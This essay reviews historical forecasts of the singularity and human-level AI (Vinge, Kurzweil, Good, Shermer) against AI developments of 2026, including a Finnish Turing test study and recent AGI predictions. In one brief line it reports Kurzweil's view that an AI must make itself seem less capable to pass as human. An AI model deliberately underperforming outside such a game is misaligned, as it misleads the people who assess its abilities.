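A longer test took place in Finland in May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models are trained on less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They let the model write its own instructions for playing a human. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, judges correctly identified the human 17 times, mistook the machine for the human 16 times and were undecided 3 times.

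The judges did worst when they relied on language. They took colloquial words and missing commas as signs of a human, but the model's replies contained both. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. With only 36 games, Segersven and Henttonen could not rule out that such judges would be right about two-thirds of the time over a longer series, and that rate would matter a great deal in Kapor's bet.

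His side also helps choose the judges, who will probably know which questions to ask. By 2026, part of the machine's difficulty is that it has more knowledge than a person would. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness human for lacking knowledge that any AI should have. Kurzweil himself said in 2024, according to the New Republic, that an AI has to make itself seem less capable to pass as human.

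The Turing test no longer measures quite what Kurzweil wanted it to. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he wrote that passing it would indicate intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans". GPT-4.5 fooled people for five minutes, but later models far surpassed it at mathematics and programming. If Kurzweil wins the bet, he will have been right about when a machine would pass, but passing will have meant less than he thought.

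### The signs Vinge listed

In 1993 Vinge described what people should notice as the singularity approached, and what they would see if it was not coming.

| Sign | What it would mean | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over higher and higher levels of work | Approaching | Present in software and mathematics |
| A shrinking elite does the productive work, and technology causes lasting unemployment | Approaching | Not established |
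| Radical ideas become commonplace faster | Approaching | Nobody has an agreed measure |
| Hardware improvement levels off in the early 2000s | Not coming | Did not happen |
| Engineers cannot automate complex design work | Not coming | Did not happen |
| Nothing "wakes up", and no runaway follows | Not coming | Undecided |

The clearest result concerns hardware, where the particular failure that Vinge described has not occurred. Individual processors stopped getting faster at the old rate in the 2000s, but engineers made further gains by running many of them in parallel, and the amount of computing a dollar buys kept doubling. Design work has not proved impossible to automate either, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

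Vinge also predicted that critics of thinking machines would get good press until computers matched the brain, and that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well beyond it. The first prediction fits the years up to 2012. He was right that a computer as fast as a brain would not be enough by itself. The AI chips bought in the last quarter of 2025 could together perform about 5 × 10^21 16-bit operations per second at peak speed, or about half a million times Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 for one brain.

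The prediction about jobs is harder to judge. Vinge expected "true" technological unemployment, which would show up in employment figures, not in tests of what machines can do. A laboratory that lets AI write its code may employ as many engineers as before to decide what to build and check the results. Nobody can test his impression that new ideas reached the public in eighteen months instead of decades either, and he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

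The last sign in the table matters most, because Vinge called the runaway the essence of the singularity. AI does a growing share of AI research, so the feedback that Good described in 1965 has begun, though people still take part. It is uncertain whether each improvement will lead to a larger one. There may never be a test for whether a machine has woken up.

### Old forecasts and the AI of 2026

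In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These systems outperform most people at some kinds of intellectual work, and everyone at a few. They are not yet ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because they do not surpass people at everything.

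| Forecast | Event | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, probably by 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030 | Open, with four years left |
| Singularity Institute, 2001 | Its own AI surpasses humans, 2005 to 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Done in short tests, open under the rules of the bet |
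| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | Even chance of passing the Turing test by 2040 | Probably too late |
| Shermer, 2012 | Human-level AI is centuries away | Almost certainly far too late |

Shermer's forecast has fared worst among those whose dates have not yet passed. In his 2012 Scientific American column, he suggested that the pop duo Zager and Evans were probably closer than Kurzweil. Their 1969 hit placed its milestones between the years 2525 and 9595. Even a date two centuries after the column would be 2212. Machines went from winning a quiz show to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis in fifteen years, and for Shermer to be right, they would need at least another 185 to learn the rest of what people can do.

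In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala also used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight nobody could schedule. They were right that nobody had a method for predicting when the proof would come. But people who expected a very long wait because new insights were needed had assumed that humans would have to supply them all. The person surveyed at AGI-09 who expected AI to do Nobel-level research before it passed the Turing test was closer to being right.

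Vinge and Kurzweil chose better dates than most of their critics, but not entirely for the reasons they gave. Kurzweil was too optimistic about the price of computing and wrongly expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. His date held up partly because laboratories spent billions of dollars on data centres, which Moravec had not expected anyone to do, instead of waiting for a $1,000 machine to become powerful enough. Kurzweil deserves credit for the date, but his next one deserves less confidence because his errors happened to cancel.

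That matters for Kurzweil's 2045 prediction, which depends on the same curve and on people merging with machines. His predictions about the body have been much less accurate than those about AI. In 2002 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human lifespans every year, but in 2012 it was not doing so.

Vinge was less specific, giving only a range from 2005 to 2030. He was right that nothing superhuman would appear before 2005. If no machine has clearly surpassed people by the end of 2030, he will have been wrong about the timing, though by much less than Shermer.

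### The forecasts of late 2026

Two speakers at the 2010 Summit now expect human-level AI at about the time Kurzweil named. The Free Press Journal (October 2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, which means late 2028 or 2029. By artificial general intelligence he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few humans would pass this test, so a machine that failed it could still be able to do most people's jobs.

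Shane Legg uses a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", roughly a machine that can do the intellectual tasks a typical person can. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) that he put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2027 at more than 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional estimate. Legg once named 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI, so his expectations have moved by only a few years.

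These forecasts do not independently confirm Kurzweil's. Both men belonged to the circle that was familiar with his dates, and both helped found a company that benefits when people believe AGI is near. But they have worked on these systems for sixteen years and can see results before the public does.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, so they do not share Shermer's scepticism. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

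The achievements of 2026 fit that distinction. A computer can check a proof or run tests on software, so an AI system can practise on such problems millions of times and get immediate feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. Nobody can check a school reform or a peace treaty that way. If the gap persists, machines could far surpass people in mathematics for years without becoming the general superhuman intelligence that Vinge predicted.

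Their argument that institutions slow change is strongest where progress depends on real-world results. The first trial of cell rejuvenation in patients may take five years, however quickly an AI proposes the next treatment. The argument is weaker inside an AI laboratory, where the work is mostly software, the staff want to use the tools, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin in a few companies while hospitals, schools and courts changed slowly. Vinge expected a sudden change, but in that case most people would first notice that machines could do much more than they were being used for.
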